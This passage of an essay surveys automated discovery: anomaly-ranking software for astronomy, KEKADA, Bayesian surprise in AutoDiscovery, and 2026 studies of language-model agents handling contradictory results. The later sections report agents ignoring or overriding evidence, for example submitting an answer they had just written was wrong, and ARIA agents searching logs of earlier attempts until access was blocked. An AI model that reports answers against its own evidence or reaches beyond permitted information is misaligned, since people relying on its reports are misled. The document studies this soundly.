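More than two-thirds of the outliers were bogus, even though the team had used only measurements that ZTF's own software had marked as clean. Artefacts can make an object's brightness jump in ways that a star's doesn't, so they are easy to isolate. Like an autoencoder's score, an outlier score measures how unusual something is, whatever the cause. The plane of the Milky Way was the exception, probably because so many of its stars vary strongly. Of the 50 real objects there, 28 were Mira variables, a type of pulsating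 star.

Some artefacts were convincing until the expert looked beyond the 42 numbers. Four objects close together in the sky brightened and faded in step. One was a Mira variable called IW Draconis, and the other three seemed to vary only because its halo of light overlapped them. Another object appeared to flare when the asteroid Barcelona passed in front of a faint star. The expert could check the original images, star catalogues and asteroid positions, and in some cases the team made new observations with other telescopes. The expert's advantage therefore came partly from skill and partly from information the software lacked.

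Outlier scores can also miss interesting objects. The team tested this by adding 15 artificial light curves to the data. In the Andromeda field, 13 of them ranked among the first 32 outliers. But one ranked 408th, even though it was based on a real and scientifically valuable system, a pulsating star regularly eclipsed by a companion star. The expert had looked at only 101 objects in that field.

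After the expert finished, the team found that two of the 42 numbers could separate most of the bogus objects in the Andromeda field from the real ones. The bogus light curves tended to vary by much more than measurement error could explain, but with no strong regular cycle. This turned some of the expert's judgement into a simple rule, though the team derived the rule from the same 101 objects it describes.

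### Asking the astronomer after each candidate

*Exploring the Universe with SNAD* (2024) recalls that artificial effects often made up most of the high-scoring objects, and that this led the team to try active anomaly detection. In this method, an astronomer's opinion changes the ranking as the search goes on:

1. The software ranks every object by how unusual it is.
2. It shows the astronomer the object at the top.
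3. The astronomer says whether the object is interesting.
4. The software adjusts the ranking to agree better with all the answers so far.
5. It shows the astronomer the new top object, and they continue until the astronomer runs out of time.

SNAD's own program, PineForest, starts with an isolation forest. *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (2026) explains that the expert marks each object as anomalous, regular or unknown. PineForest then makes new random trees and discards some of the trees, old or new, that agree least with the expert. The useful trees isolate the interesting objects quickly and the dull ones slowly. An expert who already knows what to look for can also supply examples at the start, and as few as ten can speed up the search considerably.

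Astronomaly, another program, keeps the original ranking and adds a second stage. Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, have the user rate objects from 0 (boring) to 5 (very interesting). The software predicts ratings for all the other objects and uses them to reduce each object's original anomaly score S:

new score = S × tanh(δ − 1 + artanh(u))

Here u rises from 0.1 for a predicted rating of 0 to 0.95 for a rating of 5. The function tanh levels off at 1, and artanh is its inverse. The quantity δ is e^(d/d₀), where d measures how different the object is from the nearest one the user has rated, and d₀ is the average of d over all objects. The table shows the fraction of its original score that an object keeps.

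| Distance from nearest rated object | Predicted rating 0 | Predicted rating 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A fifth of the average | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.95 | nearly 1 |

An object very similar to one that the user found boring loses most of its score, while an object unlike anything the user has rated keeps nearly all of it. This gives the user a chance to see new kinds of object. But no rating can raise a score above its original value, so an interesting object that started with a low score rises in the ranking only if the scores of objects above it fall.

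Both programs are also limited by the measurements people choose to give them. Lochner and Bassett tested Astronomaly on galaxies described by their shape, and pointed out that it could not have found "green peas", a rare type of galaxy known for its colour.

### How much the ratings helped

Lochner and Bassett used 61,578 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo, a project where volunteers had answered questions about each galaxy, including whether anything about it was odd. They used these answers to rate the 200 galaxies with the highest anomaly scores, and then re-ranked the rest. This roughly doubled the number of interesting galaxies among the first 100 a user would see. Since it took 200 ratings to improve a list of 100, the method is useful mainly in a long search.

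*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) tested three programs: PineForest, Astronomaly and Protege. Protege is a newer version of Astronomaly that drops the original anomaly score and relies on the user's ratings. The programs searched 430,431 ZTF light curves for variable stars and 283,354 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope for merging or disturbed galaxies. Each program received 100 ratings, one at a time, and then suggested another 100 objects without further learning.

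| Found | PineForest | Protege | Astronomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable stars in first 100 | 78 | 83 | 38 |
| Variable stars in next 100 | 56 | 86 | 3 |
| Artefacts in next 100 light curves | 20 | 9 | 97 |
| Merging or disturbed galaxies in first 100 | 70 | 19 | 29 |
| Merging or disturbed galaxies in next 100 | 43 | 22 | 23 |

No program was best at both tasks. Astronomaly's suggestions for light curves were nearly all artefacts even after 100 ratings, perhaps because artefacts come in many forms and those unlike any the user had rated kept their high scores. Sreejith and Nichol also tried rating objects in one batch, as Astronomaly's developers intended, but it did no better. Sreejith had previously worked with SNAD, which made PineForest, but Protege did better than PineForest on the light curves.

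Sreejith and Nichol measured the effect of ratings more directly. They gave each program 15 examples of RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star, followed by 100 ratings, then checked where 50 other RR Lyrae stars appeared in the rankings. The share of those 50 in the top 100 rose from 4% to 96% with Protege, from 58% to 98% with PineForest, and only from 4% to 6% with Astronomaly.

With the right program, a small number of ratings can make a search far more efficient. But astronomers have long known about variable stars, merging galaxies and RR Lyrae stars. Testing a program requires a list of correct answers, and nobody has such a list for objects of an unknown kind. These results show that the programs can find more of what an astronomer already wants, but they don't show whether the programs can find something new.

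### A language model with fifteen examples

Braai needed tens of thousands of labels and gives no reasons for its scores. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model not specifically trained for the same kind of task, on about 7,200 detections from the ATLAS, MeerLICHT and Pan-STARRS surveys. For each survey, they gave the model written instructions and 15 sets of images, each with an astronomer's verdict and an explanation of it.

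Its accuracy was 91.9% for ATLAS, 93.4% for MeerLICHT and 94.1% for Pan-STARRS. Specialised networks commonly exceed 98%. Reducing the number of examples from 15 to six lowered accuracy on MeerLICHT by 1.4 percentage points, and reducing it to three lowered accuracy by about 7. The team repeated the MeerLICHT test about six months later, after Google had updated the model, and accuracy was 96.2%, so current models may well do better still.

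The instructions put much of the astronomers' judgement into words. A real source should look round. It can be dark in the difference image, because the object may have faded, but never in the new image or the reference. A bright patch beside a dark one means the images were misaligned. Polanyi might have called the ability to spot a bad subtraction at a glance tacit knowledge, but the instructions describe much of it in about a page. They don't explain how to judge borderline cases, which is the hardest part, beyond telling the model to consider the overall context and the known characteristics of real and bogus sources.

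The model also wrote an explanation for each classification. Twelve astronomers rated how well the explanations for 200 MeerLICHT detections matched the images, and the average score was above 4 out of 5. A matching explanation makes a classification easier to check, but it doesn't show that the model reached it for the reasons given. The model also rated its own explanations, and tended to give low ratings where its classification was wrong. The team added a few of these difficult cases to the examples, which raised accuracy on MeerLICHT to 96.7%. That figure may be slightly too high, because they found the difficult cases in the same data they used for the test.

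Speed was a bigger obstacle, because the model needed several seconds for each detection. At three seconds each, a single copy of the model would take almost a year to process ten million alerts, roughly what Rubin produces in a night. Stoppa and colleagues suggest letting a fast network sort the alerts first and using a language model only for the interesting or ambiguous ones.

### When the labels are wrong

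All these programs depend on people's labels, which are sometimes wrong. Duev and colleagues asked volunteers to label ZTF images, then selected 1,196 that most volunteers had called bogus and that ZTF's older classifier had also scored low. When the researchers rechecked these images, they found that about 30% of the detections were real, mostly variable stars that ZTF had observed in difficult conditions. The volunteers couldn't have known this, because they hadn't seen the light curves.

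Agreement between the volunteers and the classifier did little to rule out labeling errors, since both had judged the same images. Most of the images in the largest batch were ambiguous to the classifier, so 30% is probably much higher than the error rate for ordinary labels. The researchers corrected the labels and used the images only to test braai.

Experts also change their minds. Sreejith inspected 10,000 Euclid images and picked out 799 unusual galaxies, which both researchers then examined more closely. In the four categories where they detail the changes, they rejected, reclassified or became unsure about 46 of 327 galaxies, or 14%. Rings of stars and rings of light bent by gravity were especially easy to confuse. They didn't re-examine the other 9,201 images, so this second look couldn't find any unusual galaxies that Sreejith had missed.

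Wrong labels make a program's performance hard to measure. If a program is wrong about a share q of the detections, and a share e of the labels are wrong independently of that, then

measured error = q(1 − e) + e(1 − q)

If 2% of the labels were wrong, a program that was wrong 1% of the time would appear to be wrong about 3% of the time. Some of Gemini's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the labels, because the bogus examples from ATLAS and Pan-STARRS were detections that the surveys' own software had rejected, and some of those may have been real objects.

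Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. If labellers regularly call variable stars bogus when the weather is poor, a program will learn to do the same, and a test based on the same people's labels will count its answers as correct. The test would share the fault it was supposed to find, as OPERA's short-pulse test did. Catching such mistakes requires other evidence, such as the light curves that exposed the volunteers' errors.

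### Real, but is it important?

Real-or-bogus decisions suit this kind of training unusually well because the same question comes up thousands of times a night with the same equipment, and later images or a spectrum can often settle it. A program's training is partly specific to that equipment. Duev and colleagues planned to retrain braai if ZTF's hardware or image processing changed, and Stoppa and colleagues gave their model a new set of examples for each survey.

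Gemini also rated the importance of each detection with an "interest" score, but its instructions had already specified high interest for explosions, low for variable stars and none for anything bogus. The astronomers who checked these scores could confirm that the model had followed the rule, but not whether it could have recognised an important object that the rule didn't cover.

Ratings in active anomaly detection record one astronomer's judgement about what they want from one set of data. Lochner and Bassett note that an artefact doesn't interest most astronomers but matters to someone responsible for data quality. Malanchev and colleagues warned that their own experts might overlook an important object because they didn't know enough about that type of star, so they published all the real candidates for others to examine. Software could learn from broader signs of importance, such as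 citations, but none of these programs did.

Ratings also make the rest of the search depend on an astronomer's current opinions. If a new kind of object looks like a familiar artefact, rating a few of those artefacts 0 will push the new object down the list too. The engineers who used the Bell Labs horn in 1960 would probably have rated its excess noise 0.

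## Programs that direct experiments by surprise

Astronomers' programs for finding unusual objects sort observations that a telescope has already made, but a program that directs research also has to choose the next experiment. In 1988 Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon described KEKADA, a program that chose experiments by following up surprising results. They modelled it on the research of the biochemist Hans Krebs, who discovered in 1932 how the liver makes urea. AutoDiscovery, a recent system built on a language model, also follows up surprises, but measures surprise by how much a result changes the model's beliefs.

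### An expected range for every result

Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit put slices of liver in various solutions and measured how much urea they produced. They found that urea forms in a cycle:

1. Ornithine, an amino acid, combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to form citrulline.
2. Citrulline combines with more ammonia to form arginine.
3. Arginine reacts with water to form urea and ornithine.

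The ornithine comes back at the end, so a small amount of it can help to make a lot of urea.

*Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes KEKADA, a program that set a lower and an upper limit for the result before each experiment. A person then entered the actual result, which counted as a surprise if it fell outside those limits. For example, if KEKADA predicted from earlier experiments that liver slices with ornithine and ammonia would make urea at a rate of 2 to 10 units, a rate of 20 would be a surprise.

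KEKADA responded to a surprise by dropping whatever it was working on and investigating the surprise instead. It had five main strategies:

- Magnify the effect by changing the experimental conditions one at a time, because a larger effect is easier to study.
- Find its scope by testing related substances. If more than three of them showed the effect, KEKADA concluded that the whole class did.
- Leave out one ingredient at a time to see which are necessary.
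- If the process has several known steps, look for the one that is behaving oddly.
- Look for another anomaly that involves the same substance, and test whether both belong to one chain of reactions.

### From ornithine to glutamine

Kulkarni and Simon took their detailed example from Krebs's 1933 work on how the body breaks down amino acids. They gave KEKADA its starting surprise, that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney slices.

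KEKADA first tried to magnify the effect and failed. It then tested other amino acids, and once four had produced ammonia, it concluded that amino acids in general produce ammonia in the kidney. It could then use the information it had been given about deamination, the reaction that removes the nitrogen-containing part of an amino acid. Chemists had proposed three versions of this reaction, involving water, hydrogen or oxygen. KEKADA tested the oxygen version on alanine, because alanine was cheap and reactive, and the results fitted.

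KEKADA then tested more amino acids, predicting that each would behave like the rest. Glutamic acid produced too little keto acid, the other main product of the reaction. A side reaction might have been using up the keto acid, so KEKADA added arsenite, which blocks some reactions. It made no prediction about the keto acid but predicted that the amount of ammonia would stay the same. Both products increased, and the extra ammonia became the new surprise.

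Aspartic acid and other related acids didn't show this effect. KEKADA therefore tested whether ammonia was taking part in a side reaction. It combined ammonia with glutamic acid and got glutamine, which nobody had known played any role in metabolism. Three surprises in a row had led KEKADA to glutamine, which it hadn't been searching for.

### How much the programmers supplied

One objection to KEKADA is that Kulkarni and Simon already knew what Krebs had discovered. They gave it the relevant chemistry and based its rules on how Krebs had succeeded. Kocabas (1991), in *Computational models of scientific discovery*, also points out that the user simulated some of KEKADA's activities.

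In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argues that such programs start from essentially the same position as the human discoverers. Krebs, for example, also knew a lot of chemistry. Simon wanted to show that ordinary problem solving could lead from that knowledge to the discovery, without a special gift of insight.

Kulkarni and Simon add that KEKADA's rules were general. Of its 43 rules, 28 applied to any field, 15 applied to a particular field such as biochemistry, and none applied only to a single problem. KEKADA used 31 of them on more than one task. Besides the glutamine reaction, it rediscovered the urea cycle, the chemical structure of common alcohol, and the fact that switching on a current in one coil can produce a current in another.

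This is a good answer to the charge that Kulkarni and Simon had written the solution into the rules, but a weaker one to the charge of hindsight. All four problems ended in a discovery, so the tests can't show what KEKADA would have done with a surprise that led nowhere. Kulkarni and Simon said that KEKADA, as it stood, "would not be a good experimental scientist", partly because real scientists used many more strategies.

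Downes raises a different objection in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, that KEKADA doesn't show how Krebs actually thought. Much of the evidence came from laboratory notebooks, which scientists don't write to record their thinking. The physicist Robert Millikan's notebooks, for instance, contain columns of figures and remarks like "beautiful, publish this". Also, for much of the time Henseleit did all the experiments and took all the notes, yet KEKADA represents a single mind. These are good reasons to doubt that KEKADA shows how Krebs thought, but they don't count against using its strategies to do research.

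More seriously for that purpose, none of the five strategies checks whether the surprising measurement was wrong. Dunbar's molecular biologists, by contrast, usually suspected the method first. KEKADA would have detected some faults by accident. If the ornithine had been contaminated with ammonia, for example, the other amino acids would probably not have shown the effect. But if the test for ammonia had given false readings with every amino acid, KEKADA would have inferred a general law from the fault.

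False readings would also have diverted KEKADA, because it abandoned its current goal at every surprise. If one reading in 20 fell outside the expected range by mistake, it would have had only a 36% chance of completing 20 experiments without being diverted this way. Kocabas lists evaluating data, including handling erroneous readings, among the tasks that discovery programs still did poorly.

The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes a later program, the Urea Modeler, which reconstructs the same discovery from the complete notebooks of both Krebs and Henseleit. Its makers used the reconstruction to study, among other things, how scientists find and correct their mistakes.

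### Surprise as a change in belief

KEKADA's test for surprise was also crude. With an expected range of 2 to 10, a rate of 11 was as surprising as a rate of 20, and it made no difference how well founded the range was.

Other programs gave their hypotheses probabilities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results.

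Bayesian surprise, a measure that Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi described in 2005, uses such probabilities to say how surprising a result is. If P(h) is the probability that an observer gives a hypothesis h before seeing the data, and P(h | data) is the probability afterwards, then

surprise = Σ P(h | data) × ln [P(h | data) / P(h)]

The sum covers all the competing hypotheses. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it is zero if the data change nothing.

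If an observer thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a result raises that to 80%, the surprise is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. A result that raises the probability from 80% to 90% has a surprise of only about 0.04.

A result can be improbable without being surprising in this sense. Any particular long string of random digits is very unlikely, but seeing it doesn't change what anyone believes about the world. This measure of surprise therefore has an advantage over an autoencoder's score, which can be high for an event that has no bearing on any hypothesis.

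### How AutoDiscovery chooses what to test

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses Bayesian surprise to direct research by a language model. The system, first called AutoDS and built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, receives a dataset but no research question. The model proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, writes and runs the code, and interprets the output. All of its experiments are analyses of existing data.

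To measure the model's belief, the system asks it several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. If the model answers "true" k₁ times out of n before seeing the results and k₂ times out of n afterwards, its average belief changes from

(1 + k₁) / (2 + n) to (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

The system also calculates how uncertain each belief is and the divergence between the two distributions. It counts a surprise only if the average belief crosses 50%, or moves to or from exactly 50%. The table shows invented cases with n = 10.

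| "True" before | "True" after | Average belief | Divergence | Counts as a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 75% → 45% | 2.43 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 75% → 55% | 1.28 | No |
| 8 | 10 | 75% → 86% | 0.58 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 50% → 55% | 0.13 | Yes |

In the second row, the model went from mostly answering "true" to mostly answering "false", but the second average stayed above 50% because it includes the earlier answers. In the last row, the results barely changed the model's answers, but they still counted as a surprise because its belief had started exactly at 50%. The search gives every surprise the same credit, so the last row gets as much as the first.

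AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results above it. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each a score:

score = surprises / visits + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits)

The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches that the search has seldom visited. C sets the balance between them. Suppose C is 1, and the search has found 8 surprises in 20 visits to one branch and 1 surprise in 5 visits to another. With 25 visits to the parent, the scores are 0.97 and 1.33, so the search tries the less-visited branch next.

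Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, including one on people with Alzheimer's disease. They allowed 500 hypotheses per dataset and compared the tree search with four simpler methods:

- proposing each hypothesis independently
- following a single chain of hypotheses
- always extending the most promising branch
- keeping only the best eight candidates at each level of the tree

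All the methods used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same definition of surprise. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than the others and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. At the end, it was still finding surprises at nearly its original rate, while the other methods had slowed down. The comparison shows that AutoDiscovery is good at finding results that surprise GPT-4o, but not whether those results are worth finding.

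### Did people share the surprise?

Agarwal and colleagues had people with master's degrees or doctorates in scientific and technical subjects rate 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, with three people rating each one. They compared Bayesian surprise with three simpler ways of guiding the search, in which they just asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
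|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model says it is surprising | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

Comparing the model's beliefs before and after an experiment was far better at finding results that surprised people than asking the model directly. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but some had little familiarity with the subject. The overall figure was 67%, compared with 62% among raters who knew the subject well. The 62% is probably the better guide to what experts would think. The 67% can't be a simple average across the three levels of familiarity, because it is higher than the figure for any of them.

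The other two columns show that people found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. But the ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that a hypothesis can surprise people without mattering to them.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Feng Shi and James Evans that surprising combinations of ideas tend to have more scientific impact. This finding gives some support for seeking surprise, but it is based on published research, where authors and reviewers have already removed many artefacts. Surprise may be much less useful for judging results that nobody has checked.

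### Errors are surprising too

How well Bayesian surprise accounts for artefacts depends on how well the observer has anticipated what could go wrong. In the invented figures for OPERA, the probability that neutrinos travel faster than light rose from one in a million to about 0.1%, a surprise of only 0.006. A physicist who had ruled out any fault in the equipment would have become almost certain that neutrinos travel faster than light, and the surprise would have been about 13.8.

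In AutoDiscovery, the observer is the language model. One part of the system reviews each analysis. Two people also checked 175 analyses of one dataset and judged that about 98% had carried out the intended test properly, which is good evidence that the code usually worked. But correct code can still give a wrong answer because of chance, a hidden difference between the groups being compared, or a mistake in data collection.

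Selecting for surprise makes such errors more common among the results the system picks out. Suppose the system tests 500 hypotheses, the model's initial belief is right about 450 of them, and 10% of the analyses give the wrong answer. If the model always accepts the result, there will be 45 surprises where its belief was right and the analysis was wrong, and another 45 where its belief was wrong and the analysis was right. Half of the surprises will be errors, even though 90% of the analyses were correct.

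AutoDiscovery's surprises came more often from hypotheses that the model had rated likely but the data did not support than from hypotheses it had rated unlikely but the data did support. Some of the unsupported hypotheses may have described real effects that were too small for the dataset to reveal. A search that counts a failure to find an effect as a discovery is especially likely to mistake an undetected effect for an absent one when the dataset is small.

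### Surprising to whom?

Simon knew from experience how much surprise depends on prior beliefs. In 1935, as a student, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided money between maintaining its playgrounds and paying staff to lead activities there. According to economic theory, officials should have compared the benefit of an extra dollar spent on each. He saw no sign that anyone did, and this started his lifelong work on how people make decisions when they can't find the best option. He wrote that he would have found the officials' behaviour entirely natural if he hadn't been trained in economics.

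Evans, Petroff and King (2026), in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, imagine two graduate students whose dissertations contain the same experiments and sound findings. One writes for a subfield that already shares the intuitions behind the study, while the other writes for an equally relevant audience with different assumptions, who might change their minds. Evans and colleagues consider the second dissertation more valuable. This suggests improving on AutoDiscovery by measuring surprise against the beliefs of the scientists who might use a result, not just those of one model.

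Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their system explores the limits of the model's knowledge. They expect those limits to approach the limits of human knowledge as models improve. Better models should waste less time rediscovering what experts already know, but a larger share of their surprises could be errors. If the model in the example above were wrong about only 10 of the 500 hypotheses, and 10% of the analyses still gave the wrong answer, the system would report 58 surprises, and 49 of them would be errors.

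## Language-model agents faced with results that contradict them

AutoDiscovery only analyses data that others have collected. Other systems run a language model as an agent that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. When a result contradicts its expectations, the agent has to decide whether to doubt the result, the equipment or its own hypothesis. Four studies published in 2026 tested how well agents do this, using chemistry exercises, neuroscience papers, single-cell data and an invented equation.

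An agent can go wrong in four ways:

- Not looking: the agent never makes the measurement that would have surprised it.
- Not noticing: the contrary result is in its data, but the agent carries on as if nothing were odd.
- Noticing without acting, a phrase from Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*: the agent writes down that the evidence is missing or contrary, then gives the answer it would have given anyway.
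- Wrongly trusting: the agent accepts an artefact as a real effect.

An agent that dismissed every surprising result would never mistake an artefact for a discovery, but it would also miss every real discovery. A test that measures only one of these errors can therefore give a bad agent a high score.

### A peak between the measurements

In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) tested whether agents look in the right place. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find the equation behind an invented system with three inputs and one output. The output rose and then levelled off as the first input increased, fell smoothly as the second increased, and did not depend on the third. It also had a narrow peak that covered 7% of the second input's range and rose as high as 31 times the measurement noise.

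Each trial began with measurements at four places outside the peak. In each of the 12 rounds that followed, the model could propose up to three equations and had to choose two new places to measure. It solved the trial if its final equation predicted new points about as accurately as the noise allowed.

| Way of choosing where to measure | Trials that reached the peak, out of 32 | Trials solved |
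|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 | 0 |
| At random | about 26 expected | no equations fitted |
| Middle of the widest gap | 32 | no equations fitted |

A random measurement misses the peak 93% of the time, so all 24 would miss in about 18% of trials (0.93²⁴). Both models missed the peak in a larger share of trials than that.

Textbooks on experimental design often advise measuring where the leading theories disagree most, because the result will rule some of them out. In this problem the advice fails. After each round, software fitted the proposed equations to all the data and ranked them by the Bayesian information criterion:

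BIC = χ² + k ln N

Here χ² measures how badly the equation fits, k is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of measurements. The equation with the lowest score ranks first. A peak needs three extra parameters, for its height, position and width. After six rounds there were 32 measurements (the software measured each place twice), so a peak would add 3 × ln 32, or about 10.4, to the score. With no data inside the peak, the extra parameters would hardly improve the fit, so an equation with the peak would rank below the same equation without it.

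The leading equations were therefore all smooth curves that had to pass through the same points on either side of the gap, so they nearly agreed inside it. They disagreed most where the second input was close to zero, because the curves were steepest there. A model that measured where its equations disagreed would keep returning to values near zero.

GPT-6.1-Sol did this more than Sonnet, and took 70% of its measurements at two values of the second input, 0 and 2. Its three leading equations typically differed by less than the noise in one measurement, even where they were furthest apart, so the experiments it ran to tell them apart could barely do so. Following up surprising results, as KEKADA did, would not have helped, because there are none to follow up until someone measures in the gap.

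A single strong reading can outweigh the penalty for adding a peak to the fit. Two readings ten standard deviations above a smooth curve would add about 200 to its χ² if the curve could not bend to fit them, far more than the 10.4 penalty. Cang ran another 32 trials with Sonnet. Across all 64 trials, it measured at least one position inside the peak in 32. It solved all 10 trials in which it measured three or more positions there, 1 of the 5 with two, and none of the 17 with one.

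The perfect score makes Sonnet look slightly better than it is. Sonnet usually took those extra measurements because it already had a strong reading to follow up and enough rounds left. It solved none of the 8 trials in which the first strong reading came in the last three rounds. But the result shows that the model could follow up an anomaly competently once it had found one.

The main weakness of the test is that the models had little to work with. They could not run code, and each round began with a new prompt that listed the data and the ranked equations but left out the model's earlier reasoning. An agent that could plot its data might well have spotted the gap. The ranking may also have steered the models towards smooth curves. All 64 trials used the same basic equation, so they provide little evidence of how often real problems are like this.

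### Worlds with invented laws

Elsewhere, agents have done better at finding hidden rules. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built an agent called Albert, which uses a language model in separate roles to propose hypotheses, choose which to test, and run the experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes putting Albert into five simulated worlds, each with about five rules quite unlike the laws of nature on Earth, so that remembering real science would be little help.

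Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a world about cause and effect, it found every rule with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found no more than three of the five rules with either model. Scores had risen considerably over about six months as new models came out.

In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) set out to test whether agents could notice anomalies and reject attractive but false hypotheses. The scoring only partly tests this, because it counts correct rules and ignores wrong ones. An agent that finds three rules and makes up two gets the same score as one that finds three and stops.

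The published score is also the best of three attempts, so an agent that found every rule in 30% of its attempts would get full marks 66% of the time. ARIA's results are good evidence that agents can discover rules they could not have memorised, but they don't show how often the agents also believed false ones.

### Evidence gathered and not used

Finding contrary evidence doesn't help if the agent then ignores it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required testing one hypothesis after another, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution. The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

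The study's best-known figures come from a much smaller sample of 626 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements in the record of each run and linked those that were related. Evidence with no link to any later hypothesis or judgement counted as ignored. By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records. In 26% they revised a hypothesis because of evidence against it, and in 53% they stated at least one hypothesis that they never tested.

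| Share of records | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 68% is less damning than it sounds, because a run counts as ignoring evidence if it leaves even one piece unused. If an agent overlooks 10% of what it finds, a run that gathers three pieces of evidence will count 27% of the time, and a run that gathers ten will count 65% of the time. Sonnet, the strongest of the three models, may have done worst on the first row because it made the most tool calls and so gathered more evidence.

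The 26% is easy to misread too. It is a share of all the records, including any in which no contrary evidence came up, and so it doesn't mean that agents resisted refutation the other 74% of the time. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that even with clear contrary evidence, AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". That is too strong for Sonnet, which revised a hypothesis in 41% of its records and left a contradiction standing in 23%. (A record could count in both rows.)

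The labelling may also have exaggerated the problem. Sonnet read a few messages at a time and was told to leave out any link it was unsure about, and each missing link could make used evidence look unused. Three experts reviewed 25 of the records and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they seem to have judged the labels Sonnet proposed, so their review was unlikely to catch links it had missed. The study also has no human comparison, and even the molecular biologists Dunbar studied did not follow up about three in ten of their contrary results.

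Some of the behaviour in individual records is still hard to excuse. In one record, Sonnet was trying to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows signals from the molecule's hydrogen atoms. It simulated the spectrum of its favourite candidate, an isopropyl ester, and got a signal from six hydrogens where the real spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Then it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, explaining that simulations can have errors. But the number of hydrogens follows directly from the molecule's structure, so that part of the simulation was very unlikely to be wrong.

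Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a similar gap in computing tasks. On one benchmark, agents came across a complete solution to the task in about 80% of their runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. It isn't clear how much of this was a failure, since an agent might reasonably think using a ready-made solution was cheating. ARIA had the opposite problem in early tests. Its agents searched the logs of previous attempts, and ARIA had to block their access.

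### Agents that already know the answer

Zhang and Li designed a more direct test, in which they changed the evidence and checked whether the answer changed with it. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, mostly on which genes are active in which cells, and made three altered versions of the data for each:

1. A control version, in which they shuffled the data and renamed the cells without touching the evidence.
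2. A withdrawn version, in which they removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question.
3. A reversed version, in which the data supported a different answer.

They ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and two GPT-5.6 models on every version. The control version changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

The Claude agents got 95% of the questions right with the original data and 83% right with no data. When the evidence was missing, they said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence contradicted the original answer, they followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

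Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the same agent changed or qualified it when the evidence disappeared, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. Under this stricter standard, the score fell from 95% to 41%.

One question asked which gene "was used" to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The answer was PECAM1, a well-known marker of these cells. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, all 16 runs still chose it, and only the three Haiku runs stated that the question could not be answered from the data. Opus wrote that the gene was missing and that PECAM1 was "the only option left". When Zhang and Li instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, 11 of the 16 runs still chose PECAM1.

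These results could mean either that the agents can't analyse the data or that they favour prior knowledge when the analysis contradicts it. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes.

| Claude agents, ten questions about genes | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
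| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Met the stricter standard | 39% | 69% |

Without the names, the agents had to look at the data to do much better than guess, and they analysed it nearly as well as before. So most of them could read the reversed evidence, but their knowledge of the genes seems to have stopped them from acting on it.

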